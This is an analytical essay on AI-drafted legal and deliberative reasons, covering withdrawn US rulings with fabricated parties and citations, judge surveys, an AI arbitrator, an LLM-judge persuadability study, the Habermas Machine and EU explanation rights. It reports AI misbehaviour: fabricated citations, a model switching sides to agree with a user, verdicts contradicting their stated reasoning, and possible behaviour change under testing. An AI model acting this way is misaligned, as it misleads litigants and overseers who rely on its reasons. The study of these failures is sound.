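Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, whether or not they describe what happened inside the model. Wasserstrom defended judicial opinions similarly. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion. Whether an unfaithful explanation is safe to act on depends on what it claims. A doctor who reads that chest pain suggests heart disease can check this against the patient and the medical literature, regardless of where the argument came from. If the explanation also claims that the model ignored the patient's sex, she cannot check that by examining the patient.

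## AI-drafted reasons in courts, arbitration and public deliberation

### Two rulings that judges withdrew

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programs in public schools and universities. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not parties to the case. The order also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn statements from four people who may not exist.

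The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first version to the public docket. In a letter to court administrators that October, Wingate (2025) explained that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review, and that he had removed it so nobody would cite it. He had called the errors "clerical", meaning that they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

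Outsiders had no way to confirm that. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that an appeals judge asked whether the panel could be sure the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, the appeals court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and had the case reassigned to another judge in October 2026. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Even the corrected order cited a case that does not exist, although a local news site had questioned the citation in July 2025. The panel also thought Wingate had misread real precedents.

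The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the first order to a later motion. Wingate wrote that the clerk's office keeps its own copy, but someone reading the docket would have had to search the exhibits to find the text. Scientific journals usually leave a retracted paper online with a notice on it. Courts could do the same with flawed orders, so that lawyers would be warned not to cite them but could still see what had gone wrong.

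Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case the same month, after defence lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Neals (2025) later explained that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules, and that this opinion, too, was an early draft released by mistake. In a footnote to his final opinion, he acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but didn't mention AI. He gave the fuller account only after Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to explain themselves.

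Both judges blamed human error more than the software. That is partly fair, because anyone who looked up the cases would have found the problem. False reasons can also reach a court when nobody in the judge's office uses AI. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had signed it.

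Opposing lawyers caught the mistakes in Mississippi and New Jersey within weeks because they knew their cases and had a reason to look. If a draft leaves out a good argument for the losing side, the omission is much harder to notice and would probably not lead anyone to withdraw the opinion.

### What judges have to disclose

Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) says that more than 60 percent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026). The researchers approached 502 randomly chosen judges and got 112 replies (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). With that many replies, the 60 percent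 figure could be off by about nine points by chance alone, and judges who dislike AI may have been more or less likely to respond.

Judges disagree about what uses of AI to allow in their own offices. In Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, a third of judges permit or encourage AI, 20 percent formally prohibit it and nearly 18 percent discourage it. Neals now has a written ban on using it for research and drafting. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

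Few courts require a judge to tell the parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* summarizes the federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025, which suggests only that users consider whether to disclose. Other courts have taken different positions:

| Courts | May judges use AI? | Must they disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts (interim guidance, 2025) | Yes | They should consider it |
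| California state courts (2025) | Yes, within guidelines | They should consider it for rulings |
| England and Wales (guidance, 2025) | Yes, but they are responsible for anything issued in their name | Not generally |
| Federal Court of Canada (principles, 2023) | Not to make judgments, unless the court consults the public first | Does not arise unless the court changes its policy |

Some judges disclose their use of AI anyway. In September 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, wrote in a decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize the documents and had checked the summaries. He thought this suitable because he was deciding a procedural question on written submissions and did not have to judge any witness's credibility. A losing party who reads this knows to look for mistakes in how the decision describes the documents.

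In January 2023 the Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's right to free therapy and included its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that he had not violated due process, because he had already reached and justified his decision when he consulted the program. That sequence kept the decision with the judge, but it also means that ChatGPT's answers could not have influenced the result. To that extent, the ruling contained reasons he added after deciding.

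### Arbitrators that draft awards

Businesses often agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which the parties agree to rely on documents alone. The association says it developed the system using past construction awards. The parties upload their claims and evidence, and the system summarizes each side's position. The parties can correct the summary before the system assesses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

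Courts rarely ask the parties to check a judge's understanding of their case before she decides, and the practice deserves wider use. It would have caught Wingate's eleven extra plaintiffs. But the parties check only the summary of their case, so they discover a bad argument in the award itself too late.

A party who loses in arbitration can do little to challenge the award. Under US federal law, a court may set aside an award if the arbitrator was corrupt or clearly biased, refused to hear important evidence or exceeded his powers, but not normally because he got the law wrong. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the parties cannot widen these grounds by contract. They can agree in advance to an appeal before other arbitrators, but many don't. Awards are also usually confidential, so outsiders can't compare them to see whether the system treats similar parties alike. A reasoned award may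 help the loser understand the result, but it is much less useful for challenging that result than a court opinion with the same wording would be.

An arbitrator's signature on an AI-drafted award matters a good deal, provided that the arbitrator does more than approve the draft. In April 2025 a consumer, John LaPaglia, asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated his job to ChatGPT. He pointed to statements in the award that did not match the record. He relied on the rule that lets courts set aside awards when arbitrators exceed their powers, since a complaint about poor reasoning alone would probably have failed.

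The startup behind a service called Arbitrus has proposed letting a model decide cases without a human arbitrator. French law would not allow this in domestic arbitration, because it requires the arbitrator to be a natural person.

### Models as judges, with better and worse advocates

A judge should change her mind when she hears a good argument, but not just because one side has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well language models do this. They used fifteen appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then read the facts and one argument for each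 side. The two arguments always came from different advocates, who were randomly assigned to sides.

If advocates made no difference, each would win half the time. The researchers measured how far the results departed from that:

persuadability = |wins for one advocate − wins for the other| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25, the distance between 75 percent and 50 percent. The table converts some of the scores back into win rates. Its last column gives the share of trials in which the winner changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments.

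| Judge model | Better advocate wins, average of all pairs | Better advocate wins, most unequal pair | Winner changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

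Every set-up favoured the better advocates to some extent. A win rate of 73 percent implies that in 47 percent of those trials the side with the better advocate would have won whichever side that was, since winning those and half of the rest gives about 73 percent in total. For DeepSeek, the share of trials decided by the better advocate in this way is about 79 percent.

Changing the order of the parties changed GPT-5 nano's decision more often than a coin toss would have, even though its low score made it look like the most independent judge in the table. Suttle and Lillis suspect that such small models cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in only 11 percent of the swapped trials. Most of that may be ordinary randomness, because its answers also varied when it received no arguments, enough that two runs on the same case would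 disagree about 8 to 15 percent of the time.

In another test, each model first decided a case without any arguments, then received an argument for the side it had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took that side in 11 percent of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, but in 55 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis connect this to training that rewards models for being helpful, which can make them too quick to agree with users. GPT-5.1 did not behave this way.

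These results should make readers cautious about the reasons such a judge writes. If Claude switches sides, its opinion will presumably present the new argument as legally correct, though the model might have rejected that argument in a different format. While sorting the outputs, Suttle and Lillis also noticed that the winner a model named on its last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. They did not count these contradictions in their 24,000 trials, but a reader could at least spot them.

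The quality of the legal argument did have some effect. An advocate model given the arguments from the real case won more often than the same model without them in all eight comparisons, though by small margins. But the judge models also responded to something that people did not, since they consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate and neither of two law graduates ranked it last. Human opinion is an unreliable standard for judging the models, however, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments.

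The experiment above did not compare the models with human judges, and good lawyers surely win some hard cases before human judges too. In a 2025 experiment, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the case that Spamann and Klöhn had used to show that judges favour a sympathetic defendant without admitting it. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy. If it had written an opinion citing only precedent, that opinion would have explained its decision more accurately than the judges' opinions explained theirs. A model may therefore resist the influences that people hide but be open to others that few readers would think to check, such as the order of the arguments.

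### The Habermas Machine

Public deliberation usually has no winning side whose lawyer can draft the text. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a system that writes a statement on behalf of a whole group. Their article in *Science*, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair discussion. It works as follows:

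1. About five people each write down privately what they think about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads their opinions and writes a set of possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank these statements, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. Each member reads the statement and writes a critique of it.
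6. The language model writes new versions using the opinions, the selected statement and the critiques. The system selects one of them in the same way, and members judge the result.

The voting rule always picks a statement that would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If three of five members share a favourite, it therefore wins, however much the other two dislike it. The rule does not protect this minority, who have to rely on their own critiques and on the model to write statements that take account of them.

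The critiques seem to have had the intended effect on the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues converted all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated how closely each group statement resembled the views of the majority and the minority. The revised statements kept to the majority's position but gave the minority's critiques more weight than its size alone would suggest. Suppose three members want to lower the voting age and two think 16-year-olds know too little about politics. A revised statement might support the change on condition that schools teach politics first.

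Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and outside readers rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Participants' views also moved closer together on average. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results. The margin was narrow, however, and the human mediators were ordinary participants working for a bonus, not professionals.

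The most common criticism of the experiment is that the participants never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The final statement is also a weak record, because a condition about teaching politics would read the same whether it came from two members who still oppose the change or from three who support it. The French convention on the end of life published its vote totals and let opponents write their own pages, so readers could tell supporters' views from opponents'. The Habermas Machine already collects opinions, critiques and votes, so organizers who use it could publish these without names.

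### Summaries of what the public said

Governments have been quicker to use AI for summaries than for group statements. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used its Gemini models to sort the ideas by topic and write summaries. The summaries cover both agreement and disagreement and refer to participants' statements, so readers can check them against what people wrote.

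The organizers highlighted 2,370 ideas that at least 80 percent of voters supported. This threshold helps a city choose what to do first, but an idea that 15 percent of residents strongly oppose would still count as common ground. Because the participants volunteered, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, their votes may not represent the town.

AI can also help analyze small-group discussions, which assemblies rarely publish. In 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the conversations at an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, and used AI to trace themes in them. This could let readers follow a recommendation back to what members said, but it could also make members more guarded, as publication seems to have done at the Fed.

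In a larger 2025 project called DeliberationBank, researchers found that language models tended to underrepresent minority positions when they summarized opinions in one step. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten public questions and had another 4,500 people judge summaries of them, partly on how well the summaries represented individual views. They then used these judgments to train a program that scored summaries by 18 language models. The Habermas Machine may have done better because of its critique stage, although nobody in either project compared the two approaches directly. If that is the reason, assemblies that use AI to draft a report should show the draft to the minority before voting on it.

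### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision.

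The Court said that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data. A formula alone is not enough, but the company need not describe every step. It might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with a longer payment history. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

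"Actually applied" suggests that an explanation must be accurate, not merely plausible. A company that uses a simple scoring formula can meet that standard, but one that uses a large language model would have difficulty, because the model's explanations of its answers reveal little about what produced them.

Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the privacy law covers only fully automated decisions, so it would apply to a "robot judge" but not to the tools that courts have begun to use, such as a language model that helps judges write criminal verdicts in a Dutch pilot. This limit may be less strict than it sounds, because in 2023 the same Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A litigant could try the same argument against a judge who relied heavily on a risk score.

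Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, fits AI-assisted judging better. If a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and similar tools in arbitration. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or polish what a person has already written, so courts will have to decide whether a drafting tool is exempt.

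The right to learn about the system's "role" requires less than the standard in the Austrian case. A judge who wrote, as McNall did, that AI had been used only to summarize the documents would have largely satisfied it. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, warns that such guarantees may remain a formality if lawyers and judges trust fluent text too much to question it. She recommends strong restraint in using these systems at all. The withdrawn American rulings support her concern about trust, but they offer less support for restraint in tasks that are easy to check, such as summarizing a file that both parties have read.

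The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation in Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, but did not list Article 86 among them. People would therefore have a right to an explanation before the rules that define a high-risk system took effect. The proposal would also delay the duty to tell people that such a system had helped to decide their case, and a litigant who doesn't know that the judge used AI has no reason to ask for an explanation of its role.

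## Whether an AI's justification could serve as the record of a decision

When a judge signs an opinion that a model drafted, it becomes the court's opinion, and the losing party can appeal. The text's status would be less certain if the model had also made the decision and nobody with authority had adopted its reasons. Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters.

### The case for treating human and AI reasons alike

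In 2019 the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, whatever process produced them. He saw no good reason to reject those opinions if expert readers found them as persuasive as the opinions of human judges.

Much of the evidence about human judges supports him. Hutcheson waited for a hunch and then wrote a conventional opinion around it, and the judges in Liu and Li's experiments rarely admitted what had swayed them. Re (2024) notes in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that law clerks draft the vast majority of judicial opinions. He calls such texts "ratified rationalizations" because someone else composes the reasons and the judge endorses them afterwards.

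If people can rely on opinions like these, it is because the loser can appeal, a colleague can dissent, and lawyers in later cases can quote the court's words back to it, not because the text reports what the judge was thinking. People could presumably rely on an AI's reasons too if the same checks applied.

I think this is right, but it proves less than its supporters want. If the institutions around an opinion make it trustworthy, an AI's justification deserves similar trust only where similar institutions surround it. A model that decides alone has no colleagues to dissent, and may have no higher court to review its decisions.

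### What a persuasive opinion is evidence of

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein make the most detailed case against AI judging. They argue that readers normally take a good opinion as a sign that its author reasoned carefully, much as a teacher takes a good essay as a sign that the student understood the course. Language models weaken both inferences because they can produce the text without that reasoning or understanding.

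A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that before reading an opinion, a reader thinks the winning side is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose also that a human judge can write a convincing opinion 90 percent of the time when the winner is right and 30 percent of the time when the winner is wrong. If the opinion convinces her, the chance that the winner is right becomes:

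0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

A model might write a convincing opinion 95 percent of the time when the winner is right and 90 percent of the time when the winner is wrong. The same formula then gives a 51 percent chance that a winner with a convincing opinion is right. The model's opinions are more convincing on average, but a reader who finds one convincing learns almost nothing about whether the winner is right.

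Models seem able to argue for results chosen in advance. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, told Claude to write as a Supreme Court justice who held a particular view on racial gerrymandering, and he liked what it wrote. He concluded in 2024 that Claude was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". But his test was easy to pass, because he called Claude's decisions correct when they matched the Court's and reasonable when they didn't.

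The best reply is that human judges can use the same models. A judge's signature then doesn't restore the lost evidence, since a biased judge can get a persuasive opinion from a model as easily as anyone else. Re thinks readers may eventually stop reading opinions and look instead at who decided, what commentators they trust have said, and what the ruling will do. He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which rival AIs produce the best arguments for each side and make it clear what the right answer is, or that there isn't one.

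Courts could easily test whether an AI's justification can serve as the record of a decision by asking the same model for the best opinion on each side and publishing both. Opposing lawyers could then check whether the opinion for the losing side had to misstate a precedent or ignore a fact. If neither opinion had a serious flaw, the parties would learn that the law had not settled their case, which judges seldom admit.

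### Octopuses, divine messages and changed wording

Grimmelman and colleagues also think a sound opinion is not enough if the judge reached the result improperly. Paul the octopus "predicted" football results by eating from one of two boxes marked with the teams' logos. If a judge let an octopus pick the winner of a case this way, even a flawless opinion would not justify her ruling. A mathematical proof, however, would still be valid if the mathematician had received it in a divine message.

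Others can check the result reached by Wasserstrom's vaccine scientist, just as they can check the mathematician's. In a hard case, checking a judge's opinion may not show that the decision was right, because an opinion for the other side might also pass inspection. In an easy case, such as whether someone missed a filing deadline, it hardly matters who or what produced the answer.

Suttle and Lillis found that a model's answers depend partly on the arguments. But the answers also depend on things that should be irrelevant. Grimmelman and colleagues re-examined examples published by supporters of AI interpretation and found that changing the model, the wording or a technical setting could change the outcome. In one of the published examples, an early OpenAI model had to say whether a prenuptial agreement referred to a couple's first divorce petition or their second, and it gave "second" a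 probability of 94.72 percent and "first" 0.68 percent.

A court could ask an AI the same question in a hundred different wordings and publish how the answers split. Grimmelman and colleagues would object that someone still has to choose the wordings, and that the AI could give the same wrong answer to all of them. Both points are true, but readers are better off knowing about the split, as they are with a five-to-four vote, which also depends on who happens to sit on the court.

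### Explanations for decisions that the model did not make

AI-written reasons are most likely to mislead when people made the decision and a model only writes the explanation. Re imagines a court that currently rejects appeals in one line and starts using a model to write an explanation for each rejection. The losing parties would get reasons they could understand, but those reasons might have nothing to do with why they lost.

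In *Wisconsin v. Moeck*, the five justices in the majority shared no reason that met the Court's own test. An AI model that saw only the briefs and the result would probably have written that the Court was reasonably likely to hear the case. Lower courts might have followed that explanation, although it would have misstated the majority's reasons. The Court gave no explanation, which was bad for Moeck but could not mislead anyone about those reasons.

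*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) identifies legitimacy, transparency and accountability as the three goals behind a judge's duty to explain. Hendrickx finds that generative AI can both strengthen and impede the legitimacy of judges' decisions. The goals may also conflict, as in Re's imagined court, where the court's explanations might make losing parties more willing to accept its rulings while making the real grounds harder to find.

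Unikowsky's proposal to let AI decide veterans' benefits claims has a similar flaw. He suggests that if people worry the AI will be too strict, officials can track the share of veterans who win and adjust the model's instructions until that share is satisfactory. Each veteran would receive reasons about his own medical records. In a borderline case, however, the officials' target share might decide the outcome, and those reasons need not mention it. The target could be a reasonable policy, but the veteran cannot contest it unless the officials disclose it.

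### Disagreement, responsibility and precedent

A single model has no colleagues who might refuse to sign, though anyone can ask it or a rival model to write a dissent. That dissent could contain good arguments and predictions that readers can check later, as Harlan's did. It could not show that informed people still disagreed, as the Warnock committee's dissents did. Readers learn something from a judge's decision to write a dissent because doing so takes effort and can annoy colleagues, whereas a model will write one whenever someone asks.

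Running several different models might reveal real uncertainty, but their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. As Grimmelman and colleagues point out, models can converge on arbitrary answers.

A model also suffers no consequences for a bad decision. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, describes a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. He writes that a machine might apply the rules perfectly and explain the result, but that she was also promised a person who would listen to her and stand behind the reasons.

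Human institutions hold decision-makers accountable unevenly. US federal judges are very hard to remove, and American jurors never have to explain their verdicts. Accountability is useful because it gives decision-makers a motive to be careful and gives everyone else someone to question. A person can answer for a text they didn't write, as company directors do for accounts that their staff prepared. A court or agency could take responsibility for a model's reasons in the same way.

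A body that adopts an AI's justification as its own record might not read it properly. Avery cites experimental evidence that people defer to AI in morally complex decisions and feel less responsible for the result. Questioning the AI later may not help either. A judge can ask a clerk the next day why she cited a case, and she may remember, but a model would generate a new answer that might not reflect how it produced the original justification.

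Critics also doubt that a model will apply its stated reason in the next case. GPT-5.2 failed to do so in Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemma, but human judges also abandon their stated reasons, as the Supreme Court did with *Shelley*. A developer might be able to make a model more predictable than any court by giving it all its earlier opinions and checking its consistency in thousands of invented cases before releasing it.

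Predictability is only part of what Schauer meant by commitment, though. A timetable helps passengers predict when a train will come, but the railway company owes them a refund if the train doesn't come. Similarly, someone has to owe litigants an explanation when a model departs from its earlier reasons. This matters most when a developer replaces the model, because new judges inherit their court's precedents, while a new model is held to its predecessor's reasons only if the institution using it insists.

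### Whether it matters that a person wrote it

Some scholars think AI-written law would lack something even if all these problems were solved. Avery calls this the "hard" problem and contrasts it with "easy" ones, such as bias, for which people can at least imagine a remedy.

His evidence includes an experiment on a ruling about the permitted uses of a public park. The ruling's text stayed the same, but participants were told that the court had worked alone, had used AI for research, or had let AI research and draft the opinion and then approved it. People gave the AI-drafted ruling significantly less moral authority and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. A similar experiment on legislation had similar results.

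These results show that people care who writes the law, but they don't show that people are right to care. In Robinson and Evans's experiments, readers thought a ruling fairer when they liked the outcome, but that doesn't make popular rulings more lawful. Avery himself warns that such studies are few and their samples modest. Still, courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, so a loss of perceived authority does practical harm, and the risk of it gives courts a motive to hide their use of AI.

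Another argument is that legal judgment requires a conscious being who can hold a reason as her own and accept blame for it. Avery illustrates this with John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers notes in Chinese by following an English rulebook. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he is only matching symbols.

I doubt that an AI must be conscious for its justification to serve as a public record, since a reader can refute a bad argument whether or not its author understood it. Consciousness matters more to sincerity. Schwartzman wanted judges to publish only reasons they believe, and if a model has no beliefs, it cannot give that assurance. Readers would instead need tests of whether its reasons match its behaviour.

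### What reruns add

Such tests are easier to run on a model than on a judge. When Schauer's judge favoured mining companies, critics had to wait for a second, similar case. If a model had decided the union's case, the union's lawyers could swap the parties' roles and run the case again the same afternoon. A human judge would remember the first hearing and guess the purpose of the second.

The lawyers could also test the model's stated reason. If that reason was that the company had proved lasting harm, they could write two hundred versions of the case in which the harm was temporary and count how often the company still won. They could then restore the lasting harm and change only the company's industry. If making the harm temporary rarely changed the result but changing the industry often did, they would have good evidence, of a kind no court has ever faced about its own opinions, that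 the stated reason was not the one that mattered.

Reruns have limits, however. The lawyers would first have to run the unchanged case many times to see how much the result varies by chance. They would also need the exact model, instructions and settings, which the provider may refuse to share or stop supporting. A model might behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested. And reruns show how a system tends to decide, but not why it decided a particular case as it did. If the company wins 70 of 100 identical reruns, the union learns that it lost partly by chance. A human court's decisions may vary as much, but the losing side can't rerun the case to prove it.

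### An example: what would people think after long reflection?

Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to let people sell a kidney to a public agency. It asks an AI system what the country's adults would conclude if they had years to think, accurate information and the chance to hear each other's arguments. The idea has precedents. The philosopher John Rawls held that people justify moral views by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

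The system reports that people would accept kidney sales. The stated reason is that adults may be paid to take a risk no greater than the risks of jobs the law already allows, such as deep-sea fishing.

With only the justification, an outsider can examine the argument. She can look up how dangerous it is to donate a kidney, ask whether the same reason would let people sell part of their liver, and object that the sellers would mostly be poor. But she cannot tell whether the imagined citizens considered that objection, and the ministry can always reply that people would change their minds after more thought. No survey can settle the matter, because nobody has reflected for years under the imagined conditions. She also has no clear ground for reopening the decision, since real public opposition would only show what people think before reflecting.

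A court's opinion claims that a result is justified, and readers can dispute that claim directly. The ministry's report has a weakness that the opinion lacks, because it also makes a factual claim about hypothetical people and uses their imagined agreement to answer the real people who disagree.

With full logs, she can see how the system arrived at its claim. She might find that it simulated 5,000 citizens and that the share who accepted sales rose from 35 percent at the start to 54 percent at the end. She might also find that only 21 percent accepted them for the reason the ministry published, and that support was already falling when the simulation stopped. She can then challenge specific choices, such as when to stop the simulation and the order in which the citizens heard the arguments. If she finds an error in the data, she can ask the ministry to correct it and rerun the simulation.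 The logs still omit any influences on the simulated citizens that don't appear in their statements.

**With reruns**, she can look for those influences. Each row of this table gives invented results from 100 runs of the whole simulation.

| What she changed | Runs in which a majority accepted sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 |
| Donating is far riskier than any legal job | 74 |
| Arguments against sales come last instead of first | 46 |

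If the published reason, a comparison with risky jobs, explained the acceptance, then acceptance should have collapsed when donating became so dangerous. It fell by only 7 runs, which could easily be chance, so something else must be producing most of the acceptance. Changing the order of the arguments made a difference of 35 runs, far too many for chance.

The system may not be broken, because real people might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, even after years of thought. In that case there is no single answer to what the population would conclude, and the ministry should say so. To distinguish this possibility from a defect in the model, someone could have the system predict, before a real citizens' assembly meets, how its members will change their minds. If the system cannot predict the effects of a few weeks of deliberation, it gives people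 no reason to trust its account of several years. Even a good prediction would be only modest evidence that the longer account is right.

A commissioned dissent gives her an opponent who knows the file. The dissenter might notice that the system treated disgust at selling organs as a prejudice people would outgrow, though some people hold it as a considered moral view. The dissent could also predict that unpaid donations will fall once sales begin, giving critics a specific reason to reopen the decision in five years. The ministry should not choose the dissenter, because it might prefer a weak one. People who actually oppose sales should be able to correct the draft, since opponents in the French end-of-life convention explained their own view in ways a summary could easily have missed.

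If a human institution adopts an AI's reasons as its own, the people affected have someone to hold to those reasons. A parliamentary committee would have to say that it supports kidney sales because the risk is acceptable, instead of telling voters that they would agree if they thought harder. Its members would have to defend that reason in public, and a woman who wanted to sell part of her liver could quote it to them in support of her own case. Voters could replace the members, and a later parliament could repeal the law.

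The committee could show that it had done more than sign by publishing its provisional view before reading the system's report, and then saying what the report had changed. The committee's reasons would then be the ones that count, and the system's report would be evidence for them. Courts treat consumer surveys in trademark disputes similarly. Grimmelman and colleagues use those surveys as a comparison for what AI interpretation would have to achieve.

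### Conditions for an AI record

Hendrickx raises the possibility of a more robust duty to state reasons for judges who use AI, while acknowledging its limits. The example suggests what such a duty would have to include if an AI's reasons were to carry real weight in a public decision:

- A named person or body adopts the reasons before the decision takes effect, with enough time and authority to reject them.
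- That body discloses the model's instructions and any target that officials used to tune it.
- It logs every run, including the ones it discarded, so that nobody can rerun the system until it gives a convenient answer.
- It preserves the exact model, settings and inputs for as long as anyone can challenge the decision.
- The people affected, or an auditor acting for them, can rerun the case with changes they choose.
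- Independent testers publish how well the system's stated reasons predict its decisions in cases of the same kind.
- Someone outside the body's control prepares the case against the decision.
- The body follows the adopted reasons in later cases or explains why it won't, even after it replaces the model.

Courts literally meet few of these conditions. They keep no log of a judge's thoughts, and nobody can rerun her decision. They compensate with appeals, signed dissents and precedent. An AI system inside a well-run court would benefit from all of these, so it might need to meet fewer of the conditions, whereas a system that decides alone would need to meet nearly all of them.

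Keeping the full list would also cost too much for a parking fine, where a right to a new hearing before a person would protect people better than an archive of model settings. In larger cases, the logs may contain private information about the parties. If litigants could rerun the model freely, a rich one could try thousands of wordings until she found one that wins. If an independent auditor instead ran the changes each side requested, litigants would get most of the benefit of reruns without being able to search for a winning wording.
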